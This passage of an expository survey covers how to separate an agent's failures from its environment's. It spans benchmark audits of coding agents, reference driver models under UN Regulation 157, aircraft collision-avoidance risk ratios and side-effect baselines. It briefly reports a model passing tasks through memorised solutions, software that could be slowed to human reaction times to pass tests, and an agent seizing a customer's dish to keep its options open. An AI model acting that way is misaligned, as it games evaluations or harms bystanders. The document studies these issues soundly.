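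Other methods compare the tested policy with rival policies. Betten and colleagues run several trained policies on each test and keep the test only if at least one passes, since a test that no policy can pass gives no information about a policy's quality. This is sound, but it discards feasible tests that happen to defeat every policy in the group. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a single challenger on records of the tested agent's successes and failures. If the challenger earns more reward from the same starting state, the tested agent could have done better. They found an average of 2,518 such cases in each of five simulated environments. They conclude that an agent the challenger cannot beat is already near-optimal, but this seems too strong, because the challenger learns only from the agent's own experience, which may never include the better route.

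Action-policy testing doesn't need a rival agent to compare against. It looks for states from which the policy does worse than it could, which Eniser, Lin and colleagues call bug states in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*. Finding them directly would require an optimal planner, so the test compares pairs of states in which any solution to the harder one also solves the easier one. Suppose a robot crosses a room safely, but crashes when it starts again from the same place with an obstacle removed. Its earlier path would still have worked, so the crash was avoidable. The method can prove that a failure was avoidable, but not that one was unavoidable.

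When outcomes involve chance, Eniser and colleagues run the policy N times from each state and report a bug only if the easier state gives a lower reward in every one of the N pairs of runs. This prevents most false alarms but makes the test insensitive to small risks. Suppose a policy fails 10% of the time from the easier state and 4% from the harder one, and the reward depends only on failure. A pair counts against the policy only if the easier run fails and the harder one succeeds, which has probability 0.10 × 0.96 = 9.6%. With N = 5, the chance of this happening in every pair is about 8 in a million, so the test would almost never detect the problem, even though the policy has at least 6 percentage points of excess risk in the easier state.

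### Faulty tasks in tests of language-model agents

Benchmarks test language-model agents on fixed sets of tasks, such as repairing software or changing a flight booking. The score is usually the percentage of tasks passed. Here the environment includes the written instructions and the program that grades the result. An agent can fail because it did the work badly, because the task was impossible, or because the grader rejected correct work, but the score counts all three as the agent's failures.

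*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) separates faulty tasks from agent errors using a rule much like F_obs. The agent cannot see the tests that grade it, so it must be able to find everything it needs in the prompt, the files provided or standard knowledge of the field. If it can't, the task is faulty, even if the agent's solution was also wrong for other reasons. Misreading a clear requirement or running out of time because of an inefficient strategy is still the agent's error.

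The best-known audit is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI audited the 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required specific implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so an agent that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails.

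The highest score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404.5 of 500 tasks (scores can be averages over several runs). If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 418 tasks, or 83.6%. The top agent would then have passed 404.5 of the 418 sound tasks, or 96.8%. Its 19.1% failure rate would include 16.4 percentage points of unavoidable failure and 2.7 points of excess failure.

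But agents sometimes pass "impossible" tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible, and takes this as a sign that the model had met the problems or their solutions in training. On one task, the model's reasoning recalled the software release that introduced a parameter the hidden tests required. Suppose the top agent had likewise passed 31 of the 82 faulty tasks:

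| | Passed no faulty tasks | Passed 31 faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all 500 tasks | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Score on the 418 sound tasks | 96.8% | 89.4% |
| Failures on faulty tasks, as a share of all 500 | 16.4 points | 10.2 points |
| Failures on sound tasks, as a share of all 500 | 2.7 points | 8.9 points |

The agent fails more than three times as many sound tasks, although its published score is the same. Correcting a score therefore requires knowing which tasks the agent passed, as well as how many tasks are faulty.

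Faulty tasks also account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, they would make up a third of the failures of an agent that scores 50% and 86% of the failures of one that scores 80.9%.

The faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline, which simulates airline customer service, were close to impossible in practice. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and that more capable agents failed relatively more often. They then had language models review the records of each attempt and checked the results by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

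Kirgis and colleagues scored 13 agents by how often they would pass the same task five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. *SABER* (2025) had earlier found many of the same faults, and its cleaned version of the benchmark corrects the tasks instead of removing them. This keeps the difficulty they were meant to test, whereas removing them can make the benchmark easier.

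Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, an audit of agents that operate websites and desktop software. They reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and judged 122 to be genuine. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded and the grader was wrong, in 7 the task was broken, and 5 were unclear. One broken task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Overall, 15.3% of the failures were wrongly recorded, with a margin of error from 10.4% to 22.0%. OpenAI's 59.4% is not directly comparable, because it is a share of tasks that a strong model had struggled with. The audit's judgments are also uncertain. When two language models and two groups of people reviewed the same 104 cases, the share of failures judged to be wrongly recorded ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

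Graders also make the opposite mistake and accept wrong solutions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter tests to 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Removing impossible tasks without also checking the passes would therefore make agents look better than they are.

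Both mistakes appear in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in February as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, withdrew the recommendation after human reviewers found 34.1% of the 731 public tasks broken. An agent that passed every sound task and no others would score 65.9%, but the top score was 80.3%. Lenient tests account for part of the difference. They were the main fault reviewers named most often in 9.4% of the tasks. Even if the top agent passed all of those and every sound task, it would score only 75.3%. So it must have passed at least about 37 tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or missing requirements, which means those tasks were not impossible for it.

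## Comparing the agent with a careful and competent driver

When a planner finds a way to avoid a crash, we know that some sequence of actions would have worked. That sequence may have begun with hard braking before any sign of danger, and few people would blame a driver for not doing that. People would instead ask what a careful and competent driver would have done.

Common-law courts have long made this comparison in negligence cases. They measure a defendant against a reasonable person, who takes sensible care but is not perfect, and they generally do not lower the standard for an adult who lacks the skill to meet it. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one.

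There are also practical arguments for this comparison. Researchers can record careful human drivers, whereas they would have to calculate what a perfect driver would do, using a model of the environment and a list of permitted policies that are both open to dispute. A manufacturer also gains nothing under this standard by leaving out a sensor, because removing the microphone from the robot at the two doors does not change what an attentive person would have heard.

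For the delivery robot, the careful operator takes the road, so 6 of the bridge's 10 percentage points of risk count against the robot.

### UN Regulation 157

The comparison has legal force in UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and drive in place of the driver. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. Under the 2020 proposal, an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) point out in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* that the proposal put no numbers on either term, so developers and approval authorities could disagree about both.

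One condition in the regulation's specific rule for a car cutting in from the next lane is that the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Where no specific rule applies, the system must keep risk at least as low as a competent and careful human driver could, according to the text on the legal research site Lexploria.

An annex offers as guidance two *reference driver models*, which are simulated drivers with stated reaction times and braking. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that the models separate preventable scenarios, in which the automated car should avoid an accident, from unpreventable ones. The models cover three motorway situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead brakes, or a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower vehicle. A tester puts the model in the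 same simulated situation as the automated car. If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable.

### Calculating one cut-in

The first model comes from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. Its driver notices a cut-in once the other vehicle has moved 0.375 m sideways from the center of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, and needs another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then rises over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², close to an emergency stop. According to Tran and colleagues, the 0.75 seconds matches the figure that Japanese police and courts use. The regulation gives no reasons for its values, according to *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025), though the manufacturers' association explains some of them.

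Suppose a car is traveling at 60 km/h when a vehicle in the next lane, traveling at 24 km/h, starts moving into its lane at 1 m/s. The car is closing the gap at 10 m/s.

| Stage | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicle moves 0.375 m sideways | 0.375 s | 3.8 m |
| Driver judges the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Driver gets the brakes working | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
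| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| Total | 3.1 s | 24.7 m |

If the gap is more than 24.7 m when the other vehicle starts to move across, the model avoids the crash, so the automated car should too. If the gap is 22 m, the model crashes, and a crash by the automated car counts as unpreventable. (The model also waits until a collision is less than 2 seconds away before it brakes, but near the 24.7 m line that condition is already met.)

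The vehicle travels more than 15 of the 24.7 m before the brakes have any effect, so whether a collision counts as preventable depends mostly on the assumed reaction time. A driver who began to brake half a second sooner would need only 19.7 m.

The regulation's second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts whether the two vehicles' paths will cross and rates the danger on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. It brakes in proportion to that rating instead of starting only at a fixed threshold. Its braking reaches up to 4 m/s² when a risk is developing and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

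### How the models compare with real drivers

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded the driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years each. In each near-crash, another vehicle cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements from video and other recordings, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

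| | Careful-driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Of the 38 events, 24 would have ended in a crash if the driver had done nothing, so only those 24 can test the careful-driver model. The model crashed in 3 of them, or about 13%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 4% to 31%. In all three, the other vehicle moved sideways quickly. People tend to react faster when a situation is more urgent, but the model's response time is the same however fast the other vehicle is moving.

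The human drivers had no crashes because the researchers selected only near-crashes, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the model. The effect is probably small, since only 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The selection also excluded distracted drivers, but it did not favor skill, and two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. A model of a careful and competent driver should avoid crashes at least as well as they did.

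The Fuzzy Safety Model arguably has the opposite fault of braking too early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues also cite earlier tests by Mattas and colleagues on ordinary motorway traffic, in which the model often braked for vehicles that never left their lane. They worry that the model will sometimes have already slowed down for another vehicle's harmless wobble when that vehicle suddenly cuts in. The crash would then count as preventable even though a careful person could not have prevented it.

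Early braking is a problem if the model is meant to describe what good drivers do. It is easier to defend if the model is meant to define what people can reasonably expect of a machine, because fatigue doesn't make a computer less cautious. But needless braking has its own dangers, such as being hit from behind.

In the master's thesis *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, Solin (2025) tried both models on 48 real crashes from Volvo's accident database and also built an idealized driver that brakes at 1 g (9.81 m/s²) from the instant the cut-in begins. Solin calls 13 of the crashes frontal, meaning that the other vehicle started fully ahead and the front of the car hit it. The counts below leave out runs in which a model braked long before the cut-in began.

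| Driver | Frontal crashes avoided | Other crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Careful-driver model | 5 of 13 | 0 of 33 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 9 of 11 | 0 of 35 |
| Idealized braking | 13 of 13 | 26 of 35 |

The share of crashes counted as preventable ranges from 11% under the careful-driver model to 81% under idealized braking. The 81% figure relies on hindsight, because Solin marked the start of each cut-in while looking at the path the vehicle later took. But the results also differ between the two official models, which avoided 38% and 82% of the frontal crashes, even though both are supposed to represent a competent and careful driver. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were so few crashes. Neither model avoided any of the other crashes, mainly because both account only for vehicles ahead, whereas a person might well notice a truck drifting in from alongside.

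### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo has its own reference driver model, NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents someone who is sober, alert and always looking at the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues say in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that no such human driver exists, because people's attention comes and goes.

NIEON's response time depends on the situation. Analysts mark when another road user first does something surprising, and when the evidence is strong enough that a driver should give up the original expectation, such as that an oncoming car will wait before turning. A statistical model fitted to recordings of human drivers then predicts the response time from the interval between these two moments. NIEON can brake at up to 8.3 m/s² and can also swerve. In the cut-in example, its stronger and faster braking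 would save about 2 m compared with the Japanese model if both began braking at the same moment.

Scanlon and colleagues used NIEON to judge Waymo's system in simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the 107 crashes without knowing who would use the results. Waymo then substituted its system for the human drivers wherever its vehicle and map allowed. The system replaced 52 drivers whose surprising action had started the conflict, and it avoided the crash every time. It also replaced 39 drivers who had to respond to someone else. In 20 of those cases it avoided the crash without an emergency maneuver, and in 3 another vehicle hit it from behind. The other 16 required urgent braking or steering, and NIEON was tested in the same 16.

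| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk from the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

In a conflict, the probability of failure was 25% for Waymo's system and 37.5% for NIEON. With NIEON as the baseline, the system's excess risk is therefore −12.5 percentage points. NIEON also crashed in all four conflicts in which Waymo's system crashed, so a test like the one in Regulation 157 would class all four as unpreventable.

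The difference in crashes is two cases out of 16. All four authors worked for Waymo, which also supplied the simulator, the system and the reference driver. The company first released the study in 2022, and Scanlon and colleagues (2026) published it through the engineering society SAE with the same figures.

The comparison covers only emergency reactions, because NIEON takes over from Waymo's system when the conflict begins, at whatever speed and position the system has chosen. In one case, NIEON's crash was slightly more dangerous than the original because NIEON took over at the speed limit, while the human driver had been going a little slower.

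### Testing systems on crashes a careful driver would avoid

Regulation 157's models do not cover oncoming traffic. Tran and colleagues extended the Japanese model to oncoming cars that make a U-turn across the road or swerve out of their lane to pass an obstacle. The boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes can be very sharp. In one set of U-turns, with the tested car at 20 km/h and the other at 10 km/h, the careful driver crashes if the turn begins 15 m away but stops in time if it begins 16 m away.

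They then tested driving systems in scenarios where a collision was only just preventable. The systems were Autoware, an open-source system that some commercial taxis and buses use; Autoware with a "shield" that brakes hard when a collision is less than 2 seconds away; and six agents that had learned to drive with neural networks. Each system ran each of its scenarios three times.

| System | Crashes in U-turn runs | Crashes in swerve runs | Total |
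|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 9 of 72 | 44 of 72 | 53 of 144 |
| Autoware with shield | 0 of 30 | 3 of 72 | 3 of 102 |
| Six learned agents | 31 of 72 | 89 of 108 | 120 of 180 |

In total, 176 of the 426 runs ended in a crash. The systems therefore fell short of the careful driver, who avoids a crash in every scenario by braking alone. The learned agents did so at only 14 km/h. They also differed widely. One, LAV, avoided a crash in all 18 of its swerve runs, while four others crashed in all 18 of theirs. These results are not an estimate of how often the systems would crash on real roads, because Tran and colleagues chose scenarios that leave little room for error.

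The results also support the claim that these crashes were preventable, since at least one system completed each scenario without crashing. Stronger evidence comes from adding the shield, a simple braking rule, which cut Autoware's crashes in the same scenarios from 53 of 102 runs to 3 and so removed nearly all the excess risk.

Poor perception may have been a main cause of Autoware's crashes. In one U-turn case, Autoware predicted 1.7 seconds before impact that the other car would drive diagonally across and off the road, and it corrected this prediction only 0.7 seconds before impact. Comparing Autoware with a careful driver avoids having to decide whether perception belongs to the agent or to its environment, because an attentive person would have seen the car turning.

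### From single verdicts to failure probabilities

Testers usually apply reference driver models to one scenario at a time, and adding up the results does not give the excess risk. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 trips by bridge and has 10 accidents. For each accident, a tester asks whether the careful operator, going by road on the same day, would have arrived safely.

The answer again depends on what causes the accidents. If bad weather causes them all, the operator would have prevented 6 of the robot's 10 accidents. If the causes on the two routes are independent, the operator would have prevented 9.6 of them on average. The excess risk is 6 percentage points in both cases. But in the second case, the operator would also have had an average of 3.6 accidents on days when the robot crossed the bridge safely, and a tester who looks only at the robot's accidents would miss these. To be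 fair to the robot, the tester needs to run both the robot and the operator on every kind of day, in proportion to how often each kind occurs.

De Gelder and Op den Camp propose a method that does this for driving. To decide what is foreseeable, they divide traffic into categories of scenario, such as cut-ins, and use recorded driving to estimate how often each category occurs and how its speeds, gaps and decelerations vary. They then find a range of values wide enough that a car has less than a 1% chance of meeting a scenario outside it in an hour of driving. Scenarios inside the range count as reasonably foreseeable. In a trial with 63 hours of data, the range excluded cut-ins less than 0.81 m ahead and cars ahead braking harder than 5.47 m/s².

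A scenario with a 1% chance per hour is rare for one driver, but a fleet of a thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet about 100 such "unforeseeable" scenarios a day in each category. De Gelder and Op den Camp say they chose 1% because a lower threshold would need more data, and that large-scale use may need a much lower one.

Simulations of a skilled and attentive driver, run in many scenarios drawn from the same estimates, give a baseline failure probability for deciding what is preventable. Extra simulations cover situations where crashes are likely, because purely random sampling would produce very few crashes. The simulated driver crashed in about 1 in 4,100 cases when the car ahead braked, and in 1 in 313 cut-ins. An automated car that crashed in 1 in 1,000 cut-ins would therefore have negative excess risk.

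The cut-in figure looks too high for a skilled driver, and a baseline that crashes too often makes the automated car look safer than it is. At that rate, someone who met one cut-in an hour at 60 mph would crash about every 19,000 miles from cut-ins alone. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate of one police-reported crash of any kind per half a million miles in the United States. Police reports miss many minor crashes, but probably not enough to explain a gap of more than 25 times. De Gelder and Op den Camp used a simple driver model as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the result depends strongly on it.

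### Steering, and machines that could do better

Both of the regulation's models can only brake. When they crash, "unpreventable" means only that braking would not have been enough, and a competent driver might still have steered clear. Steering matters more at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of the speed difference, while the distance covered during a swerve grows in proportion to it. Suppose a car can move clear of an obstacle in one second. If it is closing at 10 m/s, full braking at 7.6 m/s² takes about 7 m and the swerve takes 10 m. At 20 m/s, braking takes about 26 m and the swerve takes 20 m.

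Olleja and colleagues could not measure how often people avoid crashes by steering, because their sample left out drivers who steered instead of braking. Tran and colleagues defend the restriction to braking as a deliberately low bar. If a driver who only brakes can avoid a crash, then any reasonable automated system should avoid it too. This argument supports holding a system responsible for crashes that such a driver could avoid, but it gives no reason to excuse the others.

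A harder problem is that the standard builds in human limits. In the earlier cut-in with a gap of 22 m, the Japanese model crashes, but a machine that began braking half a second sooner would stop in time. If a machine can brake that early but doesn't, the test still classes the crash as unpreventable. A manufacturer could therefore slow its software down to human reaction times without failing any more scenarios. All these models also apply only once a danger has appeared, so a crash can be classed as unpreventable even when the car got into danger by driving too fast.

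Supporters of the human standard can point out that the regulation uses the words "at least", which set a minimum that a regulator can raise. The law already adjusts for ability in some cases, since courts expect a surgeon to show more skill than a passer-by. Scanlon and colleagues place reference drivers on a scale that runs from the drivers in the original crashes, through an average driver and NIEON, to a driver limited only by physics. A regulator could move the standard up this scale as machines improve. But as the standard rises, it becomes less like any driver researchers can observe and depends more on the kind of calculation that the best achievable policy requires.

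Keeping both baselines avoids that trade-off. For the delivery robot, they separate the 6 points for which people would ordinarily blame a driver from another 2 that only the tunnel would remove. An engineer who knows about the tunnel has a reason to remove those 2 points, even though nobody would blame a driver for them.

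## Comparing the outcome with and without the agent

A careful human driver is a sensible standard for a machine that replaces a driver, but some machines don't replace anyone. For example, airlines installed collision alarms in cockpits where crews and air traffic controllers were already trying to keep aircraft apart. The natural comparison there is between the risk with the alarm and the risk without it. On this view, the agent is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without it, and the rest is due to the environment.

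Courts usually apply a similar test to causation, asking whether an injury would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. The comparison also suits a regulator or buyer deciding whether to have the system at all. It doesn't require a list of permitted policies or a model of human reaction times. If the delivery robot's parcel would otherwise have stayed at the depot, all 10 percentage points of the bridge's risk count against the robot.

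### The risk ratio

Aviation researchers have made this comparison since the 1980s. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which large airliners must carry, tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If a collision looks imminent, it tells the crew to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate their advice so that the crews do not move the same way. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, define the internationally accepted safety measure for such systems:

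risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Probably fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, but counting them lets a simulation treat each aircraft as a point. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference overall, and a ratio of 0 means it prevents every near collision and causes none.

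To estimate the ratio, researchers fit a probabilistic model to radar recordings of aircraft passing close to each other. They draw many encounters from the model and simulate each one with and without the system's advice. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) gives a ratio of 1.59% for the current version of TCAS II when both crews follow its advice, and 12.29% when the other aircraft has no such system. These ratios mean the risk falls about 63-fold and 8-fold, respectively.

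### Unresolved and induced risk

Suppose 100 of 1,000 encounters would end in a near collision without the system. With the system, 8 of those 100 still end in one (*unresolved*), and so do 2 of the other 900 (*induced*). The risk ratio is (8 + 2)/100 = 0.10, of which 0.08 is unresolved and 0.02 is induced.

Now compare this system, A, with a system B that leaves only 4 near collisions unresolved but induces 6.

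| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions prevented | 92 | 96 |
| Unresolved | 8 | 4 |
| Induced | 2 | 6 |
| Risk ratio | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Excess risk relative to no system | −9 points | −9 points |

Passengers as a whole are equally safe with A or B. But B endangers three times as many flights that would have been safe without it, while A fails to rescue twice as many that were already in danger. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it will prefer A. Engineers may need to make A give its advice earlier and stop B from disturbing aircraft that would have missed each other.

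The totals alone don't show how many near collisions the agent induced. If near collisions fell from 100 without the agent to 10 with it, the agent could have induced anywhere from 0 to all 10 of those that remain. A simulation can separate the induced near collisions from those the agent failed to prevent, because it can run the same encounter with and without the agent. This is impossible when comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers.

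*ACAS safety studies* (Carpenter, 2004), a short history written for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives a practical argument for looking mainly at total risk. A regulator who requires the collision avoidance system will probably one day have to answer the charge that it caused a collision, but one who does not will probably have to answer sooner for a collision that the system would have prevented.

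The induced share can still be large. Arino, Carpenter and colleagues estimated it for European airspace in *Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe* (2002), as a percentage of the risk without the system. ACAS II is the international name for this type of system.

| Situation | Risk ratio | Unresolved | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft equipped, ideal pilots | 22.9% | 9.2% | 13.7% |
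| Both aircraft equipped, ideal pilots | 3.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| European airspace as a whole | 29.9% | 25.4% | 4.5% |

With ideal pilots, the system induces more near collisions than it leaves unresolved. The induced share is much smaller in the airspace as a whole, partly because that estimate includes aircraft without the system and pilots who ignore its advice. Advice that nobody follows cannot cause a collision, so a low induced risk can mean either that a system is good or that people aren't using it.

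Pilots who follow the advice slowly are a bigger problem. In another set of simulations, Arino and colleagues found a risk ratio of 9.0% when pilots responded as intended, of which 3.7 points were induced. When every pilot responded slowly and weakly, the ratio rose to 63.3%, of which 33.7 points were induced. The system's rules were the same in both cases, so whether the agent or its environment got worse depends on which one the pilots are counted as part of.

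### Why an international panel dropped separate limits

In 1989, a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, agreed on safety objectives for collision avoidance systems. These set separate limits for collisions the system fails to prevent (unresolved) and collisions it causes (induced). Some limits were proportions of the existing risk, and others were long-term absolute rates. According to Carpenter, the panel set the limits aside in 1993 because a system's performance depends on how people design and manage the airspace around it. The limits therefore constrained air traffic management rather than the design of the system.

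Carpenter adds that the system never met the limits, which makes the decision look convenient, but the reasoning is sound, as system A shows. Suppose air traffic control improves, so that only 10 of the 1,000 encounters would end in a near collision without the system. If A still fails in 8% of those, it leaves 0.8 unresolved. If it still disturbs safe encounters at its old rate of 2 in 900, it induces 2.2 among the other 990. The total falls from 10 near collisions to 3, but the risk ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and its induced part rises from 0.02 to 0.22. The same equipment would exceed a limit it used to meet because the airspace had become safer. Carpenter notes that a perfectly safe airspace might be better off without the system.

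ICAO found a way round this in 1997 by fixing the environment. Its standard specifies the simulated encounters and the pilots' responses, so a design passes or fails on its own merits. The system must reduce expected collisions to no more than these proportions of the number without it:

- 0.18 if the other aircraft has no such system
- 0.32 if the other aircraft has one but its crew ignores the advice
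- 0.04 if the other crew follows the advice

These limits cover only the total, so systems A and B would both pass or both fail.

Regulators can also start from the level of safety they want. *NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data*, a NASA analysis for unmanned aircraft, explains that the required risk ratio is the target risk divided by the risk without the system. If aircraft would otherwise have ten collisions in a given number of flight hours and the target is one, the ratio has to be 0.1 or lower. A system that is good enough for quiet airspace may therefore not be good enough for busy airspace.

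### TCAS II and ACAS Xa

The two parts of the risk ratio can favor different systems. TCAS II follows rules written by engineers. Its intended successor, ACAS Xa, is related to ACAS Xu, on which Mehta and colleagues tried AIProbe. ACAS Xa looks up its advice in a table that its developers computed in advance by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of collision. The delivery robot's lowest failure probability comes from the same kind of calculation, but the one for ACAS Xa also includes penalties for disruptive advice.

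Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, compared the two in simulated encounters between equipped aircraft. Of eight sets of 50,000 encounters, four would have ended in near collisions without a system and four in near misses just outside the limits. The deterministic simulations ran each encounter once without sensor errors, and the Monte Carlo simulations ran each encounter 20 times with random sensor errors. The pilots always responded as intended.

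| Type of encounter | System | Unresolved, no sensor errors | Unresolved, with errors | Induced, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | TCAS II | 204 | 208 | 17 |
| Turns | ACAS Xa | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Changes in climb or descent | TCAS II | 106 | 180 | 9 |
| Changes in climb or descent | ACAS Xa | 72 | 160 | 12 |
| Both | TCAS II | 314 | 393 | 34 |
| Both | ACAS Xa | 196 | 343 | 49 |

The unresolved figures are per 100,000 encounters that would otherwise have been near collisions, and the induced figures are per 100,000 near misses. When both aircraft flew straight, neither system had more than one failure in a million runs.

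In the most complex encounters, ACAS Xa left 38% fewer near collisions unresolved than TCAS II when the sensors were perfect, but only 13% fewer when the sensors made errors. A small sensor error can change the advice a system gives. In one encounter where only one crew responded, TCAS II left the aircraft 1,380 feet apart in one run and 53 feet apart in another, and the two runs differed only in their sensor errors.

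Official validation studies have usually simulated perfect sensors and then added altitude errors to the results, which misses such changes of advice. A follow-up paper, Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, reports that simulating the errors directly gives failure probabilities up to 8% higher for TCAS II and up to 63% higher for ACAS Xa. The 63% applies to encounters with turns only, where ACAS Xa hardly ever fails. One possible explanation is that its developers tuned it using the simpler method.

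ACAS Xa also induced more near collisions than TCAS II wherever aircraft changed their rate of climb or descent. In the most complex encounters, it left 50 fewer near collisions unresolved per 100,000 potential ones, but induced about 15 more per 100,000 near misses. It would therefore do worse overall than TCAS II if near misses outnumbered potential near collisions by more than about 3.4 to 1. At 9 to 1, as in the worked example, the risk ratio would be 0.70% for TCAS II and 0.78% for ACAS Xa.

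These figures do not show which system is safer in real traffic, because Stroeve did not weight the encounters by how often they occur and tested a development version of ACAS Xa. Stroeve also points out that induced risk depends on the distance that counts as a near miss. A 2022 EUROCONTROL study cited in the paper used encounters modeled on European traffic and found ACAS Xa 16% to 24% safer when pilots follow the advice. That study is better evidence about the overall result, though it added altitude errors afterwards, which probably favors ACAS Xa.

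How pilots responded mattered more than the choice of system. When each crew had a 10% chance of ignoring the first advice and never reconsidered, between 1.0% and 2.1% of near collisions remained with either system, because both crews ignored the advice 1% of the time. A late response can be worse than none. In one ACAS Xa encounter described in Stroeve's follow-up, the aircraft passed 450 feet apart when one crew did nothing, but had a near collision when that crew responded slowly.

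### What counts as doing nothing

Crews and controllers carry on as before when a cockpit alarm is switched off, so it is fairly clear what would happen without the alarm. It is less clear what would happen without an agent that acts in the world itself. Researchers ran into this problem while trying to prevent *side effects*, such as a robot breaking a vase because its instructions mentioned only the box it had to carry across the room.

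In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give an agent extra reward for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other tasks. If the agent breaks a vase, for example, it can no longer do tasks that need the vase. But this reward also encourages the agent to interfere with what other people do. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eaten sushi can't be used in later tasks.

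Their solution is to run an imaginary second agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Suppose the real agent would need n steps to complete some later task and the imaginary one would need m. In a world without chance, the reward for that task is γ^max(n, m), where γ is a number slightly below 1. If the customer eats the sushi when the agent does nothing, m is infinite and the reward is zero whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the dish.

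With an exact calculation, the agent interfered once per run without the baseline and never with it. With a neural network estimating the rewards, it interfered an average of 0.64 times per run without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

Krakovna and colleagues explain that the baseline represents what happens by default. That outcome may be bad, but the agent did not cause it, so it is not a side effect. They do not settle how to choose the default outside simulations that have a "stay put" action. One proposal they cite treats doing nothing as switching the agent off.

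Switching off does not work well as a baseline for an agent already in motion. Suppose a delivery robot is halfway across a bridge. It has a 6% chance of an accident if it continues and a 20% chance if it switches off, because it would then block the path. If it had never left the depot, the chance would be zero. The excess risk of continuing is therefore −14 percentage points relative to switching off and +6 percentage points relative to never having left.

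The baseline's starting point also affects what an agent learns. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the baseline restarts at every step, then once the door is open, doing nothing means leaving it open. The vase breaks in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. If the baseline starts at the beginning of the run, doing nothing means staying at home with the door shut, so a broken vase counts as an effect of the agent's actions.

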